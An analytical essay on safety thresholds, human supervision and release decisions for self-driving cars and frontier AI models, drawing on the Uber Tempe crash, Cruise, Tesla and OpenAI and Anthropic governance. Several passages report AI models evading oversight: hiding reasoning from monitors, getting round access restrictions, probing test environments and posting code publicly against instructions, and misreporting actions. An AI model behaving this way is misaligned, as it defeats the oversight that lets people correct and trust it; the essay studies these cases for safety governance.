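The last point is true, and a safety team should write down its cars' weaknesses. But Cruise's driverless cars had covered only a few million miles, so the figure of one per 300 million had to come largely from modelling. A good average also does not answer Koopman and Widen's objection about developers leaving known faults in place. Cruise could have kept its cars away from schools and construction sites until it had fixed the problems, though this would have meant a smaller service.

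The published material does not show that the cars had missed one of Cruise's own thresholds. If they had, a written waiver would at least have recorded how much risk the company was accepting and for how long. Without a waiver, staff can get used to a hazard because it has been on the list for months.

### Telling a justified revision from a convenient one

Thresholds need revision because developers set many of them before they have much experience. It helps to check whether the reason for a change predates the test result. OpenAI wrote its clause about rivals in April 2025, well before any of its models reached the Critical level, so it did not write the clause to allow a particular release.

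OpenAI's rewriting of its whole framework in 2026 is a more mixed case. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified safeguards to a Critical standard. In the same text, OpenAI predicted that it would update the framework before any model got that far, so it had planned a revision long before Astra. But on 18 August, 11 days after it said that it could not rule out the Critical level, it was still rewriting a document that mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI had by then paused many Astra workloads until they met a tougher standard, so the revision seems to have made its rules stricter. Even so, a company that writes its rules when it already has a model to judge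 by them is strongly tempted to write rules that the model can meet.

New evidence about the danger, or about how well the test measures it, should also support the change. California had such evidence when it stopped collecting reports of every routine takeover from self-driving companies, because the counts were a poor measure of safety. Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge was competition, which is not evidence of either kind. Competition may make a pause less useful, but it does not make an inadequately protected model safer, and Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge.

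A revision is also more convincing if a named person who does not gain from the release signs it, rather than a management team with a launch date to meet.

Finally, an exception should expire, for example after a set date or mileage. If nobody has to renew it, it becomes the new standard, as happened with damaged seals at NASA. OpenAI's clause has no expiry date, but it is partly self-correcting, because OpenAI must stay more protective than the careless rival and so has to tighten its safeguards if the rival does. Anthropic removed the pledge permanently.

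A developer can be right to revise a test even when it finds the reason only after a failure. Engineers may learn then that a sensor on the test track was faulty, or that a model failed because the instructions contradicted each other. But people look much harder for mistakes in a test they have failed than in one they have passed, and correcting only failed results will gradually make the test easier. The developer should therefore also run the corrected test on earlier versions that passed.

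### What an unreleased model can still do

Postponing a release protects the public only from uses that would come after it. OpenAI divides a model's life into research in isolated environments, internal deployment to staff, and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each new stage. A model that fails the review for external deployment may already have passed the review for internal deployment and be in use inside the company.

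A company may never intend to release such a model. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model called Model 2, which was noticeably better than its predecessors at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release it and described it as one of many exploratory versions. If a developer applies its strictest tests only before a public release, a model like this could be used extensively without ever undergoing them.

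On 24 November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. According to the article's opening, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026), some insiders think the problem can be fixed and others want companies to stop training new models entirely.

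Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that the sources had two main worries. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to get round safety restrictions for a higher score, and the most advanced models increasingly hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations that satisfied the people monitoring them. Both problems would make GPT-6.1 Astra's faults harder to fix, because training against bad behaviour may only teach a model to conceal it.

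Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing whether to keep the strongest models for internal use or offer them only for certain purposes, such as business, science and mathematics. Neither company had made a formal decision, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company also had a responsibility to monitor training and internal use. Some employees feared that executives would put profits first. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* found no response from executives to that allegation in the report.

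Outsiders cannot check what anonymous employees say about models that nobody else has seen, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the companies' own disclosures support part of the account. Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026) describes an OpenAI report from July about an internal model designed for long tasks. The model was told to share its results on Slack, the company's messaging service, but it spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its test environment and then posted a proposed code change publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. In October Anthropic reported that its models had exploited software flaws, submitted real online forms and got round restrictions on their access to data and tools. It said the effects were limited and involved no customer data or internal systems.

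These incidents are good evidence that unreleased models sometimes go beyond their instructions. They are much weaker evidence that nobody can make such models safe enough to release, and the employees disagreed about this.

Keeping a model internal reduces misuse by outsiders, who can reach it only by stealing it or with an insider's help. It does much less to reduce the risk that the model will act without authorisation, since staff may give it more access than a customer would. A developer that postpones a release because of this risk must also decide whether staff may keep using the model and what they may let it access. If GPT-6.1 Astra was unsuitable for customers because it was too likely to exceed its instructions, the same fault mattered to any OpenAI employee who gave it access to the company's code.

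## Deploying with human supervision

A developer can often still use a system that misses its safety threshold if a person supervises it. The safety this adds depends on what share of the system's failures the person catches, and that share tends to fall as failures become rarer.

### What a supervisor changes

The rate of harm is the system's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that the supervisor misses. If the system has *f* serious failures per mile and the supervisor catches a share *c* of them, the rate of harm per mile is

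*h* = *f* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose a robotaxi has a serious failure once every 400,000 miles and its supervisor catches 80 per cent of these failures. Harm then occurs once every 2 million miles. The engineers improve the software until it fails half as often, but the supervisor gets bored and catches only 50 per cent. Harm then occurs once every 1.6 million miles, so the better software has made the service more dangerous.

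| Miles per serious failure | Share the supervisor catches | Miles per harmful event |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 80% | 2 million |
| 800,000 | 80% | 4 million |
| 800,000 | 60% | 2 million |
| 800,000 | 50% | 1.6 million |
| 800,000 | No supervisor | 800,000 |

If a system fails half as often but its supervisor misses twice the share of failures, just as many failures get through. A small lapse by a very good supervisor is enough to cause this, since catching 90 per cent of failures instead of 95 doubles the share missed from 5 to 10 per cent.

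Failures this rare make supervisors' boredom easy to understand. At an average of 25 miles per hour, a car takes 16,000 hours to cover 400,000 miles. That is about eight years of full-time work, so most supervisors would leave the job without ever seeing a serious failure.

The developer also has trouble measuring what share of failures its supervisors catch. If it recorded 30 serious failures in 12 million miles and its supervisors caught 24 of them, the true share could be from about 61 to 92 per cent. At one failure per 400,000 miles, harm could then occur as often as once per million miles or as rarely as once per 5 million.

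The formula is also a little too simple. Darkness or glare that makes the software fail may also hide the danger from the supervisor, so supervisors may be least likely to catch the failures that matter most. Supervisors can also cause crashes, for example by braking hard when the car was already handling the situation safely.

### The Tempe crash

The best-documented failure of supervision is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, had data from the car and video of the person at the wheel. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last six seconds before the impact.

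| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected the pedestrian | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay before any braking | Still looking down |
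| About 1 | Still holding back the brakes | Looked up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switched off as the operator took control | Turned the steering wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour. Its software had detected her in plenty of time but could not predict her path, because each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Uber had also made no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although its operators regularly encountered them and trained for them.

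Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not warn her that it had begun. If the hardest braking the software allowed could not prevent a crash, the car would not brake hard to make it less severe.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Her longest look, on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash, lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 40 miles per hour to travel more than a quarter of a mile. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

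The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The cars were still far from ready to drive alone, since they were struggling to reach 13 miles between interventions. Evidently, an operator can stop paying attention to a system that still fails often if most trips on a familiar route are uneventful.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Marc Green, who writes about human error in accidents, argues in *Death By Uber 4* that this is the wrong way round, because loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 routine trips. His argument is persuasive about drifting attention but less so about the operator's choice to play a television show. Still, the NTSB itself concluded that people are "very poor" at monitoring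 automation for failures, so a developer should plan for inattention whoever is to blame.

Uber had instead removed several things that could have made up for it. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried a second person, who used a laptop to record unusual events. Uber then gave the driver a tablet for that task and cut the crew to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Although watching the road wasn't the second person's main job, they would probably have noticed the driver watching a television show.

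Uber also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done somewhat worse.

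The test cars had cameras pointing at the operators, but managers seldom checked the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they used it to identify 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Nine lost their jobs and nine had to retrain. Investigators found no sign that, before the Tempe crash, anyone had reviewed video of the operator involved. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

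When Uber resumed testing self-driving cars in December 2018, it put two people in each car and kept Volvo's braking system on. A camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited the cars to 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop. None of these changes required operators with unusually good concentration.

### Experiments on attention

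Google had seen the same problem several years before the crash. In late 2012 it lent some employees cars that could drive themselves on freeways. The employees promised to watch the road at all times and knew that cameras were recording them. They soon began doing other things, and one turned round to search the back seat while the car was travelling at about 65 miles per hour. Google's self-driving unit, now Waymo, gave up on a product that needed a driver's constant attention and worked on cars that needed no driver.

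Drivers can also fail while looking at the danger. Victor and colleagues, in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), had 76 people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to avoid an obstacle in its lane. Twenty-one drivers (28 per cent) crashed into it with their eyes on the road. Some had expected the car to deal with it. A camera that checks where a driver is looking would not have detected that mistake.

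Warnings help, but drivers can learn to respond to them without necessarily watching the road. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, published results from 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. The drivers learned how long they could ignore the car's attention reminders before these escalated, and responded just in time.

How quickly drivers take over from an automated system depends heavily on what they were doing just before. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang and colleagues compared 129 experiments. People took control more slowly if they had been holding a device or looking away from the road, and faster if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover. A developer that tests takeovers with drivers who expect one will therefore overestimate how well ordinary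 drivers will do.

Most of these experiments involved ordinary drivers or simulators, and trained operators who work short shifts in pairs should do better. None gives a catch rate that a robotaxi company could put into the formula. Still, given their results, 80 per cent is an optimistic assumption for a lone supervisor after months of uneventful driving.

### Tesla's monitors in Austin

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin gives an idea of how often supervised cars can still crash. Until late January 2026, nearly every car carried a safety monitor in the passenger seat. By then Tesla had reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or about one per 57,000 miles, according to EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles*. The 95 per cent interval, from about one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000, is wide because there were so few crashes. It doesn't account for errors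 in the mileage, which is extrapolated from about 700,000 miles that Tesla had reported up to November.

How Tesla's cars compare with human drivers depends on which human crashes are counted. American drivers have about one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, which would put Tesla's crash rate at nearly nine times theirs. But companies must report even minor contacts by automated cars to the federal road safety agency, while human drivers often don't call the police after a minor scrape. If unreported crashes are included, the human rate rises to roughly one per 200,000 miles, and Tesla's is 3.5 times as high.

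The second comparison is fairer but still rough. Nobody knows exactly how many small crashes people fail to report. The national average also includes long highway drives, while Tesla's cars drove on city streets. Tesla's count includes crashes that other people probably caused, such as one in which a city bus hit a stationary robotaxi. Allowing only for chance, the interval for Tesla's rate means the factor of 3.5 could be anywhere from about 2 to 6.

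Because the monitors prevent some crashes, comparing the cars' crash rate with that of human drivers makes the software look safer than it is. If the monitors had prevented half of the crashes that would otherwise have happened, the cars alone would have crashed about once per 29,000 miles, and if they had prevented 80 per cent, about once per 11,000. Tesla has not published the share of crashes its monitors prevent. Monitors who can only stop the car can keep it from hitting a parked van, but they cannot move it out of another driver's way.

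Outsiders also had little detail about what the cars had done. At the time, Tesla withheld the written description of every crash as confidential, while Waymo and several other companies published theirs. Tesla first reported a July 2025 crash as causing only property damage. In December it amended the report to add that someone had gone to hospital with a minor injury.

EVXL argues that Tesla's cars did worse than Waymo's, which had about 50 reported incidents in Austin with around 200 vehicles and no human supervisor on board. That may well be true, but the article doesn't give Waymo's mileage in Austin, so we can't tell from these figures which company's cars crashed more often per mile in the city.

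After Tesla began removing the monitors, other cars carrying safety staff appeared to follow some of the cars without them. These staff can help passengers after a breakdown or crash, but unless they can stop the car in front, they can't prevent it from hitting anything, so such a ride is much closer to driverless operation than to supervised driving.

Remote operators can introduce new failures. Tesla's crash total later rose to 17, including two crashes in which a remote operator was driving, and UA.News then counted five such crashes across the country. A remote driver sees the road through cameras after a short delay. At 25 miles per hour, a car would travel about 18 feet during a half-second delay. The known crashes mostly happened at low speed, when an operator was moving a car that could not continue by itself. Remote driving is a reasonable way to move a stuck car, but a developer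 should count the crashes it causes as part of the service's risk.

### Claims about Tesla's test drivers in Houston

A lawsuit made public in July 2026 alleges that Tesla supervised its test drivers in Houston too little. The plaintiff, Javier Medrano, managed the test fleet there before Tesla launched its local robotaxi service. According to Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing*, he claims that Tesla raised the number of cars and operators he oversaw from 15 to 38, although its own safety baseline was 15 operators per manager. He also claims that test drivers worked an average of 60 to 80 hours a week.

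Medrano's duties included auditing camera footage, riding with the operators each week and investigating incidents. If the 38 cars ran around the clock, as he alleges, they would have produced 912 hours of driving a day. A manager who spent eight hours a day watching footage would have seen less than 1 per cent of it. Even with 15 cars, the figure would have been about 2 per cent, so a company needs software to pick out the footage worth checking.

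The complaint describes an accident at 2:05 a.m. on 30 March 2025. Medrano says he was so sleep-deprived when the operator called that he gave unsafe guidance and later could not remember the conversation. Electrek reports that the test car hit a member of the public, but Kenney (2026), in *New Lawsuit From Tesla Manager Calls Self-Driving EVs 'Rolling Hazards'*, reports that another vehicle sideswiped the test car. Only the first version suggests that the test car or its operator was at fault.

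Tesla dismissed Medrano on 1 May 2025. He says the company blamed him for failing to delegate and then replaced him with three people. He is representing himself and wants his job back. Tesla did not respond to Electrek's request for comment, and no court had ruled on his claims when the lawsuit was reported. He has an interest in the outcome, but Tesla's staffing records and camera footage should make many of his claims easy to check.

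SlashGear's *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit* reports that the complaint also alleges Tesla trained operators to wait until the last possible moment before intervening so that it could gather data. If an operator takes over early, the developer may never find out whether the car would have recovered, but at 40 miles per hour, each extra second of waiting takes the car another 59 feet towards a possible collision. A developer can study late recoveries more safely in simulation or on a test track.

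### Aurora's observers

Less than three weeks after its driverless launch in April 2025, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat of its trucks at the request of PACCAR, which builds them. Aurora's chief executive, Urmson, explained in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (2025) that PACCAR wanted someone there because the trucks contained certain prototype parts. He wrote that the observer would not drive and that Aurora's testing had shown the trucks did not need one.

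Some trucks had already carried an observer in the back. Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) explains that the observer could take over after a truck pulled over for bad weather, which the software could not yet handle. Two days before Aurora's announcement, a short seller, which profits if a company's shares fall, published a report suggesting that Aurora and PACCAR disagreed about when the trucks should start driving alone. The truck maker's logo was missing or covered in Aurora's launch photographs.

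None of this proves the trucks were unsafe. Aurora had closed its safety case, which drew on 2.7 million tests. But its trucks had driven just over 6,000 miles without a driver, and even with no failures, that distance would rule out only failure rates above about one per 2,000 miles. PACCAR also knew its own parts better than Aurora did and had less to gain from an early launch.

If the observers never intervened, as Aurora intended, they did not affect the rate of harm, and the company could fairly count the miles as driverless. Aurora should count any takeover to avoid a crash as a failure of the driving system. Whether observers intervene matters more than where they sit, although intervening is much easier from behind the wheel.

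In July 2026 Aurora launched new trucks with nobody in the front seats. A roadside assistance worker may still ride in the back on some trips but does not supervise the driving (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*). The company closed another safety case for the new truck and hardware before the launch. By then its trucks had covered nearly 440,000 miles that it counted as driverless.

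Aurora removed the observer by starting with new trucks from another manufacturer, while the original objection remained at least partly unresolved. Morgan Stanley analysts noted that PACCAR and Volvo had still not fully approved operation without an observer, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*.

### When supervision can end

A supervised car's crash record measures the car and the supervisor together. If a fleet drives a million supervised miles without a crash, the rule of three implies that the combined rate could still be as high as one crash per 333,000 miles. If the supervisors caught 80 per cent of failures, the software alone could be failing as often as once per 67,000 miles. The developer therefore needs a good estimate of how often supervisors catch failures to infer the software's failure rate from the crash record.

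The developer can recover much of this information by replaying each takeover in simulation. If the supervisors took over 500 times in that million miles and four of the replays end in a crash, the best estimate is that the car alone would crash once per 250,000 miles, much more often than the clean record suggests. At 95 per cent confidence, the rate could be as high as one crash per 109,000 miles.

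Waymo explains that simply replaying recorded traffic isn't enough, because the other vehicles don't respond to the simulated car. If the car brakes, the vehicle behind continues as recorded and may drive straight through it. In a closed-loop simulation, the other vehicles react, but the result then depends on how realistically they do so.

Supervision should end only when the software meets the threshold without a supervisor's help. Suppose the threshold for the invented robotaxi is one serious event per million miles. The improved version meets it with a bored supervisor, at one per 1.6 million miles, but misses it without a supervisor, at one per 800,000. Removing the supervisor would double the rate of serious events. To be 95 per cent confident that the software meets the threshold alone, the company would need about 3 million miles without either a serious event or a takeover that prevented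 one.

The supervisor may also do other jobs, such as noticing smoke, helping confused passengers and moving a broken-down car out of the road. Before removing the supervisor, the developer has to show that the car, the remote staff or a roadside team can do each of these. The car must also recognise when it can't continue, and stop somewhere reasonably safe. A supervisor's presence can hide weaknesses in that ability, because people tend to take over before the car has to use it.

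Evidence that supervisors have stopped paying attention is a reason to improve the supervision. Because even a supervisor who catches only half of the failures prevents half of the harm, such evidence doesn't justify removing supervision unless the software meets the safety threshold without it.

### Whether driver assistance can become driverless

Companies disagree about whether they can turn a driver-assistance product into a driverless system by gradually improving it. Tesla has taken this approach with software that its customers supervise. Google rejected it after watching its employees use such a product, and Waymo has had paid operators supervise its cars until the cars could drive alone.

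The main argument for Tesla's approach is its scale. Customers drive roughly 29 million miles a day with the software on, so the company sees rare situations that a fleet of a few hundred test cars might not encounter for years. Customers pay for the cars and the fuel, and they get some use from the product in the meantime. Engineers can also look for possible faults by studying the moments when drivers take over.

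Tesla now has some evidence that driver assistance can develop into driverless operation. It has run driverless cars in several cities, and in October 2026 it reported 3.1 million miles without a counted injury. But those cars also had company monitors during the early stages, remote staff and, according to former employees, months of local preparation, so their record does not show that customers' supervised miles would have been enough on their own.

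Critics argue that a driverless car is a different kind of product from a driver-assistance system because it has to detect and handle its own failures instead of handing them to a driver. That may require extra sensors or back-up brakes, which can't be added through a software update. Tesla has already faced this problem with its older Hardware 3 computer. According to SlashGear, Musk admitted in April 2026 that cars with that computer would never drive themselves.

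Waymo similarly argues that cameras alone are not enough for safe driverless service at scale, and its cars also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A separate system in each car checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo sells the approach it is defending, but the argument for an independent check is sound, since a car without a human supervisor needs something else to catch its mistakes.

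The other objection is that, in the years before the car is ready, customers see fewer failures to keep them alert as assistance improves, and no supervisor checks on them. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018, both in cars that drivers had to supervise constantly. Paid operators get bored too, as the Tempe crash showed, but their employer can shorten their shifts, add a second person and review the video.

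Tesla's results have weakened the claim that driver assistance can't lead to a driverless car. The objection that drivers may stop paying attention while the car still needs supervision remains valid, and it is strongest for a system that drives very well but not yet well enough to be left unsupervised.

### Human approval of AI agents' actions

Developers of AI agents supervise them in a similar way when they require a person to approve certain actions. A coding agent might ask before it deletes files, installs software or sends data over the internet. Unlike a driver, the approver can usually take as long as they want, because the agent waits for an answer.

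Approval works best when a single action is clearly dangerous and the request shows exactly what that action will do. A person who sees that an agent is about to erase a customer database or publish private code can refuse. Approval works much less well when each step looks harmless and only the sequence is dangerous, or when the approver has to rely on the agent's description, since a model like GPT-6.1 Astra may misreport its actions. The request should therefore show the actual command and its effects, taken from the computer system rather than the model's summary.

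Human approval also cannot stop actions that never trigger a request. If an agent finds a way around its restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems, the reviewer has nothing to refuse. Limits on the agent's network access and permissions have to address that risk.

The attention problem returns when requests are frequent. If an agent asked for approval 200 times a day and one request in 10,000 were dangerous, the approver would see a dangerous one about every 50 working days. Spending ten seconds on each request would take about 33 minutes a day. If the agent asked only about its ten riskiest actions each day, the approver could spend over three minutes on each in the same total time, but this helps only if the dangerous action is among the ten.

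Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of its permission requests. Most of the actions were probably fine, so the high rate does not prove carelessness. In a separate analysis published in February 2026, the company found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so some of them seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

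Medicine has a longer record of the same habit. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of the warnings their prescribing software gave them. Many of the warnings were irrelevant to the patient, which is a good reason to override them but also teaches doctors to expect the next one to be irrelevant. In Utah's prescription pilot, by contrast, doctors wanted more information before 9 per cent of the renewals the AI recommended, so they were evidently reading the recommendations.

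Careful and careless approvers can have the same approval rate. A developer can test how many dangerous requests its approvers catch by planting harmless imitations among the real requests, as airports do by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. If approvers stop 45 of 50 planted requests, the developer can estimate that they catch roughly 90 per cent of dangerous requests of that type. Planted requests also give approvers a reason to keep looking. But they have to be as hard to recognise as real dangerous requests, and the developer can only imitate dangers it has already thought of.

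## Deciding who can stop a release

Stopping a release requires authority over a whole model or fleet, not just over a single agent action, as an approver has, or a single car, as a safety driver has. The person who can stop a release is often also responsible for the launch date and the budget.

### The roles at a gate

Engineers and testers produce the evidence for a release. A reviewer who did not build the system then challenges that evidence, for example by asking which tests the team left out. A decider approves or blocks the release and accepts the remaining risk on the company's behalf. Someone may also hold a veto, the power to block a release that the decider wants to approve. Someone also has to hear appeals from staff who think the decider ignored a danger, or from a product team that thinks a reviewer blocked a safe release.

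An independent reviewer may stop far more unsafe releases with a veto than with only the power to advise. Suppose a product team would approve 20 per cent of unsafe releases, and the reviewer would miss 20 per cent of those. If the reviewer has a veto, 4 per cent of unsafe releases get through. If the reviewer can only advise and the chief executive overrules half of the objections, 12 per cent get through.

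Vetoes also stop safe releases. If the team and the reviewer each wrongly object to 10 per cent of safe releases, together they hold up 19 per cent. A second reviewer with a veto would cut the share of unsafe releases that get through to 0.8 per cent but raise the share of safe ones held up to 27 per cent. These figures assume that each party's mistakes are independent of the others'. A reviewer who sees only the results the product team chose to present will probably miss what the team missed, so a veto won't help much.

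When one executive holds several of these roles, some checks disappear. If the person who produces the evidence also makes the decision, nobody has a strong reason to look for tests that were left out. If the person who makes the decision also hears appeals, staff with an objection must persuade someone who has already rejected it. Even an honest executive can fail in this way, because a person who alone weighs safety against growth leaves no record of disagreement for others to examine.

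### Uber's missing safety manager

Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees in March 2018, but no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. When the NTSB investigated the Tempe crash, it found that the head of operations was responsible for assessing that risk on top of other duties. The unit also had no formal safety plan and no document stating which departments and staff were responsible for assessing risk.

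This arrangement could easily have let through the decision to cut each car's crew from two people to one. Uber called the cut an operational decision, and it let the company run more test cars. A head of operations wants more cars on the road, but at Uber the same person was also supposed to ask whether the change was safe. A separate safety manager might have agreed, but would have had more reason to ask who would notice if the remaining operator stopped watching the road.

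The NTSB traced Uber's failings to an "inadequate safety culture". It also criticised Arizona's transport department for insufficient oversight. In a letter to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, it said safety risk management requirements were needed for any company testing automated vehicles on public roads. Outsiders can't easily measure a company's culture, but a regulator can check whether a named person has the job of assessing risk and whether that person also runs operations.

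### Cruise's decision to keep driving

Cruise had safety staff, and they asked whether the company should stop its cars. On 2 October 2023, one of its robotaxis hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how the company responded, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with California's utilities commission.

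At a meeting of senior leaders the next day, the safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix to help the cars detect people underneath them or outside the area immediately around them. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided the data did not justify a shutdown, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case".

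They could point out that this was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than 5 million miles, according to the engineering writer Luu's notes on the report. But one injury in 5 million miles is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate as high as about one per million miles. The average was also no answer to the staff's question. The staff had learned that a car could hit someone and then drive on with the person underneath, and a good record would not stop the next car from doing the same.

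Cruise's driverless cars kept running in California for another three weeks, until the state suspended the company's permit on 24 October. Cruise then paused driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles. It said it had developed a software update that would have kept the car stationary after the collision.

Safety staff could raise the question of grounding the fleet, but the two executives who ran the business decided it. Luu notes that Vogt also insisted on approving any video or media statement before its release, which gave him a large say in what outsiders learned.

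However, nobody took charge of telling regulators the whole story. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October, but the presenters relied on a video to show it and did not mention it themselves. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in three of the meetings. A paralegal had the authority to decide alone whether the company's ten-day report to NHTSA needed new information, and filed it without mentioning the dragging. Quinn Emanuel concluded that there was "no captain of the ship", but did not find that employees had set out to mislead regulators.

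Cruise and General Motors hired the firm, which interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but none of the regulators. It did not assess whether Cruise's cars or safety processes were adequate. Its report is therefore good evidence of who made the decision, but not of whether the fleet should have stopped.

Its recommendations have the same limit. Quinn Emanuel wanted a chief safety officer or senior engineer, together with a regulatory lawyer, to approve every accident report. This would let safety staff block a report but would not give them the power to keep the cars off the road.

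### Who decides at Waymo, OpenAI and Anthropic

| Company | Who reviews a release | Who decides | Can the reviewer block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Specialists, who report the results for each safety method | Senior staff, who weigh the reports together | A specialist advises, and the senior group can block |
| OpenAI, under its 2025 framework | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees | The chief executive or a person the chief executive names | The group only advises, but the board can reverse the decision |
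| Anthropic, under its 2025 policy | The Responsible Scaling Officer, with advice from staff and outside experts | The chief executive and the officer | The officer shares the decision, and the board and trust hear of it before the company proceeds |

No single specialist at Waymo can veto a release, but a serious enough finding can still block one, as happened in a case that Favarò and colleagues mention. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, the company also monitors whether the cars in each release meet the measures on which it based its approval, so the people who approved the release can find out whether they were right.

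OpenAI's strongest internal check is the board's Safety and Security Committee. When the company restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee would be able to halt a release even if the model had met OpenAI's risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the non-profit that controls the company but not on the company's board, which gives him some distance from its commercial decisions. He declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release.

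It is also unclear who made the decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems explained it in public, which suggests that her team had influence, but the chief executive may have had the final say.

A board can also have a formal power that it can't use in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. The dispute was not about a particular release, but a committee that wanted to block a popular product against the wishes of the chief executive, employees and investors would have good reason to expect similar pressure.

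The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can appoint a majority of its board. The trust does not approve releases, but it could replace directors who repeatedly ignored safety concerns. That would probably come too late to stop a release planned for next week. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent.

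Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and called for a way to take complaints about the officer to the board. The 2026 rewrite added outside review of some Risk Reports, but the reviewers cannot veto a release.

### What outsiders can compel

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators inside a company could watch how its staff train and use a model, instead of testing a finished model for a few days. However, a company that has only made a pledge can still choose the evaluators, limit what they see and end the arrangement. Unless embedded evaluators have the right to publish their findings or stop a release, they are advisers, like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

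The White House accord of 29 September has a similar weakness because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Illinois law requires AI developers to undergo outside audits. An auditor can reveal that a company ignored its own reviewers, but a bad report can stop a release only if the law requires the release to stop.

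Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can restrict a model's sale, order its withdrawal, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model. That matters most when a developer publishes the model's weights, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

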